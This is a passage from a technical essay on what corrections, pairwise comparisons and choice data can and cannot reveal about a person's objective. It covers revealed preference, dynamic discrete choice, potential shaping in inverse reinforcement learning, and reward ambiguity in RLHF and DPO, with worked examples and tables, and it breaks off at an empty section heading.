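A preference order specifies only which of two options is better, and many utility functions describe the same order. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that an estimate of utility can be wrong even when the estimated order is correct at every step.

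Normalising scores so that their squares add up to one fixes their overall size but lets the differences between them vanish. With three options, scores of about 0.576, 0.577 and 0.578 meet this requirement and rank the options correctly. Successive estimates can bring the scores closer together while keeping the order. In the limit, all three options score about 0.577, which describes a person who doesn't care which one they get.

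A better convention fixes the ends of the scale. Chambers and colleagues study choices between lotteries over sums of money, where everyone agrees that more money is better, and give the smallest sum a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1. They prove that, for a broad class of preferences over such lotteries, utilities scaled this way converge whenever the preferences do. Choices between lotteries depend on the spacing between utilities, because how good a middling prize is determines when someone would give it up for a gamble on the best one. Corrections seldom involve such choices. Without choices between lotteries, or some assumption about the form of the objective, corrections can reveal at most the order of trajectories.

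### Pairs that no experimenter chose

In these convergence results, an experimenter decides which pairs to ask about. In learning from corrections, the agent's behaviour supplies one option and the overseer supplies another, usually close to the first. Nobody chooses the pairs to cover the full range of trajectories.

The first condition that corrections fail to meet is therefore density. The agent produces only trajectories that its current policy favours, and the overseer changes them slightly, so large parts of the space never come up. As the agent improves, its trajectories may cluster in an even smaller region. The version of the theorem that allows for mistakes does not apply either, because the pairs are not independent. Each correction changes the agent's behaviour and therefore what the overseer sees next. Corrections that the overseer never makes complicate the inference further.

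The requirement to compare every pair of trajectories fails too. Suppose the arm can pass the laptop on the left or the right, and the overseer always widens the clearance on whichever side the arm has taken. No correction moves the arm from one side to the other. Adding 10 to the score of every left-hand route would leave each of these comparisons unchanged, so even unlimited corrections of this kind could not show which side is better. A chain of corrections can link distant trajectories, but linking a left-hand route to a right-hand one requires at least one correction that moves the arm between sides.

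An assumption about the form of the objective can make up for some of the missing pairs. Chambers and colleagues note that when people judge lotteries by expected utility, which is a weighted sum of probabilities, comparisons within a small region can determine the preference everywhere, provided the region has some extent in every direction. Similarly, if an objective is a weighted sum of features, small corrections near one route can reveal how to rank all routes, as long as they change the features in enough different combinations. The inward pushes that always changed laptop distance and edge distance in the same ratio would not be enough. Corrections on each side of the laptop would also be insufficient if "which side" were itself a feature, since none of them changes which side the route is on. Whether local corrections support conclusions about distant trajectories therefore depends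 heavily on whether the assumed formula is right.

Very small corrections raise a further difficulty, familiar to economists from shopping data. A purchase reveals the rate at which a shopper would trade a little of one good for a little of another. Mas-Colell's *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* (1977) gives an example by Lloyd Shapley in which these local rates do not determine the preference, even though the shopper's whole pattern of demand is known. In 1978 Mas-Colell proved that preferences fitted to richer and richer purchase data converge to the true one if purchases do not change too abruptly with income and meet a condition at the boundary of the range. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers and colleagues observe that Shapley's example poses no problem for pairwise choices, because comparing options directly distinguishes preferences that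 produce the same demand. But a correction so small that it shows only which direction improves on the current trajectory is more like a purchase than a pairwise choice, so learning from it may require similar smoothness assumptions.

### What the overseer considered

Samuelson's reasoning also assumes that the person noticed the option they did not choose. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, give the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results. The best item may be on the second page, so the choice does not show that the person prefers the chosen item to those they did not see. If a person could be ignoring any option at any time, their choices would be compatible with every possible preference.

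Masatlioglu and colleagues infer some preferences by assuming only that removing an option a person was ignoring does not change which options they consider. Suppose a control panel lets an overseer nudge the arm, raise it or stop it. With all three buttons working, the overseer nudges the arm. When the raise button breaks, the overseer stops the arm instead. Losing the raise button changed the choice, so the overseer must have been considering raising the arm. They chose to nudge it while considering raising it, so they prefer nudging to raising.

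The same behaviour does not show whether they prefer nudging to stopping. They may prefer stopping but have overlooked it when all the buttons worked, or they may prefer nudging but have overlooked it when only two worked. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, in their model, only reversals of this kind and chains of them reveal preferences. A perfectly consistent person may reveal nothing about their preferences, because someone who notices only the option they choose would behave the same way. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) extends the approach to people whose attention varies from one occasion to the next, as an overseer's probably does.

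How much this matters in practice depends on how much attention we assume people pay. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, applied the model to data from a choice experiment with ten options, and so 45 possible comparisons. For 63% of the participants, it revealed no preferences. They then assumed that each person considers at least two options before choosing. This revealed at least five comparisons for every participant and nine on average, about a third of what full attention would reveal. Fewer than 1% of the participants who fitted the original model failed to fit the new one.

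Corrections have an advantage here because an overseer who corrects an agent has normally noticed at least two options, the agent's behaviour and the replacement. This supports reading a correction as an improvement on what it replaced, but not as the best possible correction.

### Wrong guesses about the choice set

A learner that treats a correction as the best option available must guess the choice set, the options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study what happens when this guess is wrong in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

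Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by whether the best option was available to the person and by how the robot's assumed choice set differs from the real one. They tested each class in simulations on four small grids containing lava, with 24 randomly generated cases per class. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their choice set, and the robot inferred a reward function from it. The table gives the mean regret, which is how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the correct choice set. A negative figure means the error helped.

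| Class | Was the best option available to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds unavailable options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds unavailable options | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.059 |

Freedman and colleagues prove that the regret from A1 and A2 errors averages to zero if both kinds are equally likely and the person would choose the same option from either set. This is because swapping the real and assumed sets turns a case of one into a case of the other with the opposite regret. The errors still affect the robot's confidence, since A1 tended to make it too sure of its conclusions and A2 not sure enough.

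B3 had by far the highest mean regret, although its median regret was zero, like that of every other class. A few very large regrets raised the mean, the largest being 24.7. In one case, both routes available to the person were long and full of lava, and the person chose the slightly better one. The set of routes the robot assumed were available contained only that route and better ones, so the person seemed to have chosen the worst route. The robot wrongly concluded that the person wanted long routes and lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

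Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err toward assuming a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But a large set can lead to B2 errors. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they had also considered one that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. That one extra route produced a regret of 0.666. The evidence comes from small simulated worlds and mostly from random choice sets, so it is better evidence of which errors can be disastrous than of how often they occur.

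The suggestion also suits demonstrations better than corrections, because a demonstration, unlike a correction, comes with no record of a rejected alternative. A learner that assumes the overseer chose only between the correction and the behaviour it replaced will usually leave out some options the overseer considered, which is the mild error of class A1. This error loses information, but it cannot lead the learner to infer a preference for bad options when the overseer was choosing the best of several bad ones. Even this two-option set can be wrong if the overseer did not know what the agent was about to do. Someone who pushes the arm away from the laptop may not realise that the robot was already planning to turn, in which case they never compared their push with the route the robot records as rejected.

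## Equivalent objectives in tasks with many steps

A correction to a single step is harder to interpret than a choice between whole trajectories, because a step matters both for what happens now and for where it leads. Suppose the cup-carrying arm is about to turn left and the overseer makes it turn right. The overseer would make the same correction whether the left turn was bad in itself, perhaps because it was sharp enough to spill the coffee, or was harmless but put the arm on course for the laptop.

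Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act so as to collect reward over time, keeps these two reasons apart. The reward r(s, a) is what the agent gets immediately for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step from now is worth 9. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that someone who acts well can expect from there on. The action value Q(s, a) adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged over the states that might come next:

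Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

An overseer who thinks ahead chooses corrections using Q, so a correction is evidence about Q, and the learner has to infer r from Q.

A small task shows why this is difficult. In state A, the arm can take action b, which leads to state B, or action c, which leads to state C. From B or C, it makes one last move and the task ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Reward for b | Reward for c | Reward on leaving B | Reward on leaving C | Q of b | Q of c |
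|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function (the true one) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second reward function | −8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −8 + 9 = 1 | 0 |

The first reward function rewards b itself, while the second penalises b but gives a large enough reward at B to outweigh the penalty. Because b is better than c by exactly 1 under both, an overseer with either objective would change c to b.

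### What choices reveal about action values

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Their models describe people who choose repeatedly among a few options while thinking ahead, such as a bus operator deciding when to replace an engine. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that these models closely match those of inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour. In both fields, people usually choose actions with higher Q more often, but not always:

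π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s and the sum runs over all the actions available there. Economists explain the variation by circumstances that the person sees and the observer does not. Machine-learning researchers often obtain the same formula by assuming that the person has some preference for varied behaviour.

Taking logarithms of the formula for two actions and subtracting gives

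log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Hotz and Miller used this relation in 1993 to recover differences in action values from choice probabilities. In the small task, under both reward functions, the overseer chooses b about 73% of the time and c about 27%. The logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, which is the gap between the two action values. Adding 100 to both values would not change the probabilities. Choices made in A therefore show how b compares with c, but not how good it is to be in A rather than somewhere else.

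Even the size of the gap depends on how much random variation we assume in the overseer's choices. An overseer with a gap of 10 and ten times as much random variation would also choose b 73% of the time. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of fixing the amount of variation at one and measuring rewards in that unit.

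Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) established how much remains unknown. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) counts the unknowns. A task with 100 states and four actions in each has 400 rewards. The probabilities of the four actions in each state must sum to one, so observing choices gives only 300 independent numbers. That leaves 100 unknowns, one per state, however long the person is observed. This count assumes that the observer knows the discount factor and the probability of each outcome. Rawat and Rust also treat the discount factor and the person's beliefs about outcomes as unknown, which makes the number of unknowns much larger.

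An observer also cannot identify the discount factor from choices alone. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) explains that for any discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1, some reward function fits the choices perfectly. An overseer who gets 1 from b and ignores the future behaves in A exactly like a patient overseer with the second reward function. To narrow the range, an observer can compare situations that differ in future prospects but not in immediate reward. For example, one study of textbook demand assumed that a book's expected resale price affects what it will be worth later but not the benefit of having it now. Abbring and Daljord prove that such a comparison can still leave several possible discount factors.

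### Potential shaping

The missing number in each state has a simple interpretation. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), with zero for the end of the task, and change the reward for each step from s to s′ into

r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. On any path, the agent gains a state's discounted number when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves. Everything cancels except the number for the starting state, which is the same for every path from there. The values of all the options at the start therefore change by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

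The second reward function in the table is a shaped version of the first, with Φ(B) = −10 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. Arriving at B now adds 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so the reward for b falls from 1 to −8. Leaving B adds 10 back.

If people choose according to the formula above, and the reward depends only on the state and the action, this is the only ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that it remains however rich the data are. When the next state is uncertain, the average of Φ over the possible next states takes the place of Φ(s′). A suitable Φ can turn the reward for any given step from positive to negative, so the choices alone cannot show whether a step is good or bad in itself.

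The robots in the earlier sections seem to avoid this problem because they learn only a few feature weights. A reward function with three weights usually can't assign an arbitrary number to every state, so the formula can supply the missing information if it is correct. But some natural features bring the ambiguity back. Suppose one feature measures how much closer each step brings the cup to its goal. Without discounting, every route that reaches the goal makes the same total progress, so the weight on progress doesn't affect which of these routes is best, and choices between them can't reveal it.

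### Anchor actions

Economists usually supply the missing information by assuming the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action, and they often set that reward to zero. Under the choice formula, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so the value of a state is the anchor's action value minus the logarithm of the probability of choosing it. The anchor's action value is its known reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Combining these gives one linear equation per state, with only the state values unknown. Solving the equations gives V, adding log π(a | s) gives Q for every other action, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state gives the rewards.

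In the small task, B and C each have only one action, so the analyst has to supply the reward for that action. If the analyst assumes zero for both of these actions and for c, the method returns a reward of 1 for b. If the analyst instead assumes 10 for leaving B, the method returns −8 for b. The overseer's choices are the same in both calculations, so the two reward functions differ only because of the anchor.

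An anchor can fix the reward of a single action or, as the method of van der Laan and colleagues also allows, the average reward in each state under some reference policy. For example, it can require that the rewards in each state sum to zero. But this is still an assumption about the person's objective, and Abbring and Daljord note that the usual zero-reward version of it cannot be refuted from the person's choices.

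Sometimes there is good reason to believe the assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, so zero is a natural reward for quitting. For a robot, the closest equivalent is an emergency stop. But stopping an arm while it holds a full cup over a laptop is probably worse than stopping it over a bare table, and anchoring both at zero would carry that error into every other reward.

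Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate the effect of a wrong anchor in a model of firms entering and leaving a market. If an analyst sets firms' fixed running costs to zero when they are really positive, staying in business looks too profitable. The model still reproduces every observed probability of entry and exit, but only because its estimates of entry costs and scrap values are too high. Because the estimated entry costs are too high, the model overstates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of them. If the analyst sets scrap values to zero instead, the predicted effect can have the wrong sign.

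### A reward function that always fits

There is also a way to fit the choices perfectly without learning anything about what follows each action, which is to set

r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

The exponentials of these rewards sum to one in every state, so every state has a value of zero. The action values then equal the rewards, and the choice formula returns the original probabilities. In the small task, these rewards are about −0.31 for b, −1.31 for c and 0 for the last moves.

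Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator and point out that it generally differs from the true reward. It counts all of an action's consequences as part of that action's immediate reward, as if the overseer cared only about the present step. If the second reward function were the true one, log π would omit both the penalty for taking b and the benefit of reaching B. A learned reward may therefore predict every correction and still misrepresent the overseer's reasons for making them.

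The same estimate can serve the narrower purpose of comparing policies. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in value between two policies is the same under log π as under the true reward, because log π is a shaped version of the true reward and shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Someone can therefore measure whether an update has improved an agent, and by how much, without finding the true reward. The result holds only while the discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same.

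### Perfect and imperfect overseers

Skalse and colleagues work out how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of behaviour. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which adds another source of ambiguity. If an action has several possible outcomes, only their average reward affects Q. They call any change that moves reward between outcomes without changing this average an S′-redistribution.

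| What the learner knows | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Q for every state and action | How reward divides between possible outcomes |
| A noisy policy in every state | The same, plus potential shaping |
| Trajectories from a noisy policy | The same, plus all rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any difference that leaves the same actions optimal |
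| Trajectories from a policy that uses every optimal action | The same in visited states, and almost everything about the others |

The noisy policies in the table, which include the one the choice formula describes and a close relative of it, reveal more than a perfect policy does. An overseer who always takes b shows only that b is better than c, which would be equally true if b's reward were 1,000 or 0.001. If the overseer instead takes b 73% of the time, the learner can also infer how much better b is. This extra information comes entirely from the assumption that mistakes become rarer, in a known way, the more reward they lose. If people make mistakes for other reasons, the learner will misjudge the difference.

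Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which reward functions remain possible when the overseer is perfect. A reward function fits if each state can be given a value that every optimal action there achieves and every other action falls short of, by any amount. The functions that fit include all shaped versions of the true reward and many others that change how far the other actions fall short.

### When actions start to lead elsewhere

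None of this affects which action is best in the original task. But suppose someone rearranges the table so that b leads to C and c leads to B. Under the first reward function, b is still better, by 1 to 0, but under the second, c is better, because b scores −8 and c scores 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. As when the laptop moved, we cannot tell from the overseer's earlier choices which action is now right.

The reversal happens because the second reward function gives −8 for taking b, wherever b leads. Shaping in its original form depends on the actual step between two states, so the penalty of 9 would apply to any move from A to B. After the rearrangement, c would lose 9 and gain 9 back, and b would still be better by 1. Rawat and Rust note this difference between the two forms, but knowing about it does not solve the learner's problem. Nobody has seen c lead to B or b lead to C, so if rewards depend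 on the next state, the data do not constrain the rewards for those two steps.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. Suppose a nudge sends the cup left or right with equal probability, and the learner knows the average reward is 1. Rewards of 1 and 1 fit, and so do 4 for left and −2 for right. If a new gripper makes the cup go left 90% of the time, the first pair still averages 1 but the second averages 3.4. Rewards of 124.75 and −122.75 also fit the old data, and their new average is 100. The theorem extends this to the whole environment. For any choice of new averages wherever the outcome probabilities change, some reward function fits all the original data and produces those averages. This holds for every data source computable from Q, including the behaviour of perfect and noisy overseers.

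The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute and the theorem no longer applies, although potential shaping is still possible and is enough to reverse the decision in the small task. The theorem also allows strange reward functions. Restricting the reward to a short list of sensible features would exclude most of them, so the warning applies mainly to flexible learners, such as large neural networks.

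Some learners assume instead that the reward depends only on the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* states that choices then determine the reward up to a constant exactly when only a constant Φ gives a shaping that changes the rewards of all actions in each state equally. In the small task, a learner that makes this assumption cannot treat b as good in itself. It has to conclude that B is worth 1.11 more than C, since 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, and after the rearrangement it will choose c. The assumption therefore produces a definite but wrong answer, because the true reward still favours b.

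When the assumption is right, it can help a great deal. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. An agent trained with GAIL, a method that imitates which states and actions an expert visits, failed completely. With AIRL, which learns a reward and a shaping term separately, the ant developed a new way of crawling. The proof that AIRL finds the true reward requires the reward to depend only on the state and each action's outcome to be certain. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation for the econirl software package, adds that the states must be well connected, because otherwise separate parts of an environment could have different constants.

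### Changes whose effects the data can predict

A new environment is only one kind of counterfactual. For some other kinds, every reward function that fits predicts the same behaviour. Kalouptsidi and colleagues test for this by writing all the unknown rewards in terms of the rewards for one reference action, which they leave free, and checking whether the predicted behaviour depends on those free rewards. In the small task, the changes they study have the following effects.

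| Change to the task | Lead of b over c, first reward function | Lead of b over c, second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Charge 2 for taking b | −1 | −1 |
| Double every reward | 2 | 2 |
| Double the reward for b only | 2 | −7 |
| Lower the discount factor to 0.5 | 1 | −3 |
| Swap the destinations of b and c | 1 | −17 |

We can predict from the data the effect of adding a fixed amount to a reward, because the amount is the same whichever reward function is true. Doubling the reward for b has a different effect under each reward function, since it adds 1 in one case and subtracts 8 in the other. A designer who wants to discourage an action can therefore add a penalty of known size to a learned reward, but can't count on a predictable result from doubling a penalty that the agent has learned.

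Removing an action is also safe. If someone blocks one of the arm's moves, all the reward functions that fit the earlier choices lead to the same prediction of how the overseer would choose among the remaining moves. Replacing one group's rewards with another's is generally not safe, because each group's rewards may contain a different arbitrary shaping term.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested the distinction on data about American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model had assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. The researchers rejected this assumption after using land resale prices as extra evidence about the value of each state in the model. The old and new models still gave matching predictions of how land use would respond in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. However, their predictions differed,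 even in direction, for the effect of raising the cost of replanting, as a fertiliser tax might.

A question that fails the test may still have a useful partial answer. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the tightest possible bounds on such counterfactuals in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*. In the small task, let d be the reward for leaving B minus the reward for leaving C. After the destinations change places, b leads c by 1 − 1.8d. If the designer knows only that d lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the lead is between 0.1 and 1.9, so the agent should keep choosing b even though the exact rewards are still unknown.

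### From full policies to corrections

Most of these results assume that the learner knows how often the overseer would choose each action in every state. Corrections supply less. On the cautious reading, a change from c to b in the small task shows only that

r(A, b) + 0.9 V(B) ≥ r(A, c) + 0.9 V(C).

The single inequality contains four unknowns and gives only the direction of the gap. Measuring the gap's size would require many decisions in the same state and a reliable model of the overseer's mistakes.

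Corrections include only some of the decisions in the overseer's policy, so they cannot distinguish between objectives that fit the whole policy equally well. Methods for recovering a reward from a full policy are also harder to apply to corrections. The anchor calculation, for example, needs the probability of the anchor action in the current state and in every state that might follow, and corrections rarely provide these probabilities.

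Rewards also remain ambiguous in states that nobody visits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, even with unlimited expert trajectories, rewards can change arbitrarily in states the expert never visits. Skalse and colleagues find that, for a perfect expert, the only remaining constraint is that rewards for leaving the visited region must be low enough to explain why the expert never leaves it. Corrections have an advantage here because an imperfect agent enters some states that an expert would avoid. An expert carrying the cup might never go near the table's edge, but a clumsy arm might, and its overseer would then have to show what to do there.

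The value of an action can also depend on who acts next. In the models above, the person who chooses now also makes all the later choices. An overseer who corrects one step usually hands control back to the agent. They may avoid a route that they could follow safely themselves because they expect the agent to follow it badly. Their correction then reflects the action's value if the agent continues, rather than its value if the overseer does. A learner that confuses the two may conclude that the overseer dislikes the route itself.

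One response is to stop trying to find the reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies an expert who can trigger an emergency stop, with a probability that depends on the current state and action. The aim is to recover the expert's best policy, starting from a useful but far from optimal agent. This avoids having to determine whether the expert stopped the agent for what it was doing or for where it was heading. This is sensible if the environment stays the same. But if the destinations of b and c are swapped, a policy of taking b in state A does not show whether the agent should keep taking b or find another way to reach B.

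## Comparisons, edits and RLHF

Developers of language models usually avoid having to account for later steps by treating a complete response as one action. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The objective remains somewhat ambiguous because the comparisons may not connect the responses that someone later wants to rank, and because the learner has to assume how an annotator's choices depend on the objective.

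### How RLHF turns choices into a policy

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the standard RLHF procedure. Developers start with a model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on a small set of good responses, which gives them a reference policy. This policy generates several responses to each of many prompts, and annotators choose the better response in each pair. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model is a network that gives a score r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. Finally, they train the policy to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, because it would otherwise drift toward responses that the reward model scores too highly.

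The reward model normally relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y beats y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

If two responses have equal scores, the annotator picks each of them half the time. If one scores 1 point higher, the annotator picks it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

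Bradley and Terry published the formula in 1952. It is the two-option case of the logit model that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. It also matches the formula given earlier for choosing between two actions, except that the score of a whole response replaces the action value.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. For a penalty of strength λ, the best policy is

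π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers can therefore put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on the choices directly. This removes a stage of training but uses the same data and the same assumption about annotators, so it leaves the same objectives indistinguishable.

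### A free constant for every prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 20 from every score for another would not change the probability of the recorded choices. The labels therefore determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts.

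In Rawat's example, the "prompt" is a bus engine's mileage, the "response" is to keep or replace the engine, and the penalty strength is 0.5.

| Mileage | Action | True reward | Reference policy | Best policy | Reward implied by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 60% | 97% | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | 40% | 3% | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 40% | 73% | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | 60% | 27% | −0.40 |

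At each mileage, the implied rewards preserve the true gap between keeping and replacing an engine, which is 1.5 for low mileage and 0.7 for high. But they wrongly rank keeping a high-mileage engine above keeping a low-mileage one. The true rewards for keeping the engine are 1.00 at low mileage and 0.20 at high, while the implied rewards are 0.24 and 0.30.

The missing constants do not affect which response to a given prompt is best, or the policy that RLHF produces. A constant multiplies exp(r/λ) by the same factor for every response to a prompt, and Z(x) cancels that factor. The constants also do not affect the difference between two models' average scores if both models answer the same prompts.

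Reward model scores are not a safe way to rank responses to different prompts, so a developer cannot use them to find the prompts that a model handles worst or to withhold every response below a fixed score. Two dangerous answers to a medical question might score 3 and 2, while two excellent poems score −1 and −2, and these scores would perfectly fit the annotators' choices between responses to the same prompt. The part of the score that all responses to a prompt share comes from the reward model's design and training procedure rather than from the labels.

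### Which responses the comparisons connect

A single prompt can have the same problem. Its responses form a graph, with a line between any two that annotators have compared. Score differences add up along the lines, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A scores 2 more than C even if nobody has compared them. But if annotators compare D and E only with each other, adding 10 to both of their scores changes no predicted choice. Scores are comparable only within a connected part of the graph. The robot arm that passed the laptop on the left or the right had this problem, because no correction moved it from one side to the other.

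A reward model that scores responses by shared features can bridge such gaps if the features mean the same thing on both sides. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how well the comparisons tie the scores together. For any two candidate scoring functions, they divide the amount of disagreement about the compared pairs by the amount of disagreement about the responses of interest. The connectivity of the data is the smallest value of this ratio. It is zero if two candidates agree on every compared pair but differ where the scores will be used. When the score is a weighted sum of features, connectivity depends on the combination of features that the comparisons vary least. The inward pushes that always changed laptop distance and edge distance in the same ratio would have zero connectivity.

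Ranking accuracy also depends on the margin, the true gap between two responses' scores. An estimate ranks two responses wrongly only if its error exceeds their margin, so a larger margin leaves room for more error. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on accuracy that improves with both margin and connectivity. In their simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

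They also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four on prompts from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, and used another reward model to supply the correct answers.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
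| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the first two datasets despite its smaller margin, which supports the idea that connectivity matters. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, so they cover fewer of the differences that matter for general requests. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and one shares its source with the test. PKU-SafeRLHF was also no less accurate than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity, so connectivity is better for spotting a serious gap than for ranking datasets.

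### When the formula does not fit

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle of choices, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 73% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues show that choices fit the formula if and only if each response y can be given a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating y′ are h(y)/h(y′).

When no such numbers exist, fitting selects the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The learned scores therefore depend on which pairs someone chose to collect as well as on what annotators prefer. If all three pairs in the cycle are equally common, A, B and C get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If nobody compares A with C, the fitted scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the model predicts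 that A beats C 88% of the time, although the true figure is 27%. The data do not reveal this error because the model fits every recorded comparison perfectly.

More comparisons of the same kind do not help. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences that had the same closest Bradley–Terry model, but only one set followed that model. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the same target in both cases. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 points for the set that did not.

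### What noise reveals about the size of a gap

Skalse and colleagues work out what comparisons cannot determine in tasks with many steps, where people compare trajectories or fragments of them. The noisy comparisons in the table follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known noise level, and every row assumes unlimited data.

| What the learner observes | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
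| The exact total reward of every full trajectory | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The scale of the rewards and rewards for impossible steps. In some environments, also any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero |
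| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least the shaping and unreachable steps of the noisy case, plus the scale |
| Choices between lotteries over full trajectories | Exactly that shaping, the unreachable steps and the scale |

The surprisingly strong result for noisy comparisons of fragments holds because the fragments include single steps and an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. If someone prefers a step to the empty fragment 73% of the time, the step's reward is 1. Real annotators are not asked to make comparisons like this.

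Noisy comparisons of full trajectories leave only one constant undetermined if people can compare trajectories that begin in different states, as Skalse and colleagues allow. The same constant then applies to every starting state. In RLHF, the prompt is the starting state, and annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so one constant per prompt remains undetermined.

As with single actions, noiseless choices show only the order of the options, which is not enough to identify the best action when outcomes are uncertain. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with even chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone comparing the outcomes ranks the prize first, the safe result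 second and the loss last.

With Bradley–Terry noise, we can in theory infer the size of the prize from the rate of mistakes. The person would pick the safe result over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were 9. No annotation project could measure that difference for a single pair. Asking the person whether they would take the gamble would settle the question with far less effort.

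The advantage of noise also disappears if the learner is wrong about its source. Suppose an annotator misclicks on 10% of comparisons and otherwise always picks the better response. The better response then wins 90% of the time, regardless of the size of the gap. A Bradley–Terry learner would infer a gap of about 2.2 for every pair, although the win rates depend only on which response is better.

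### When nobody knows the shape of the noise

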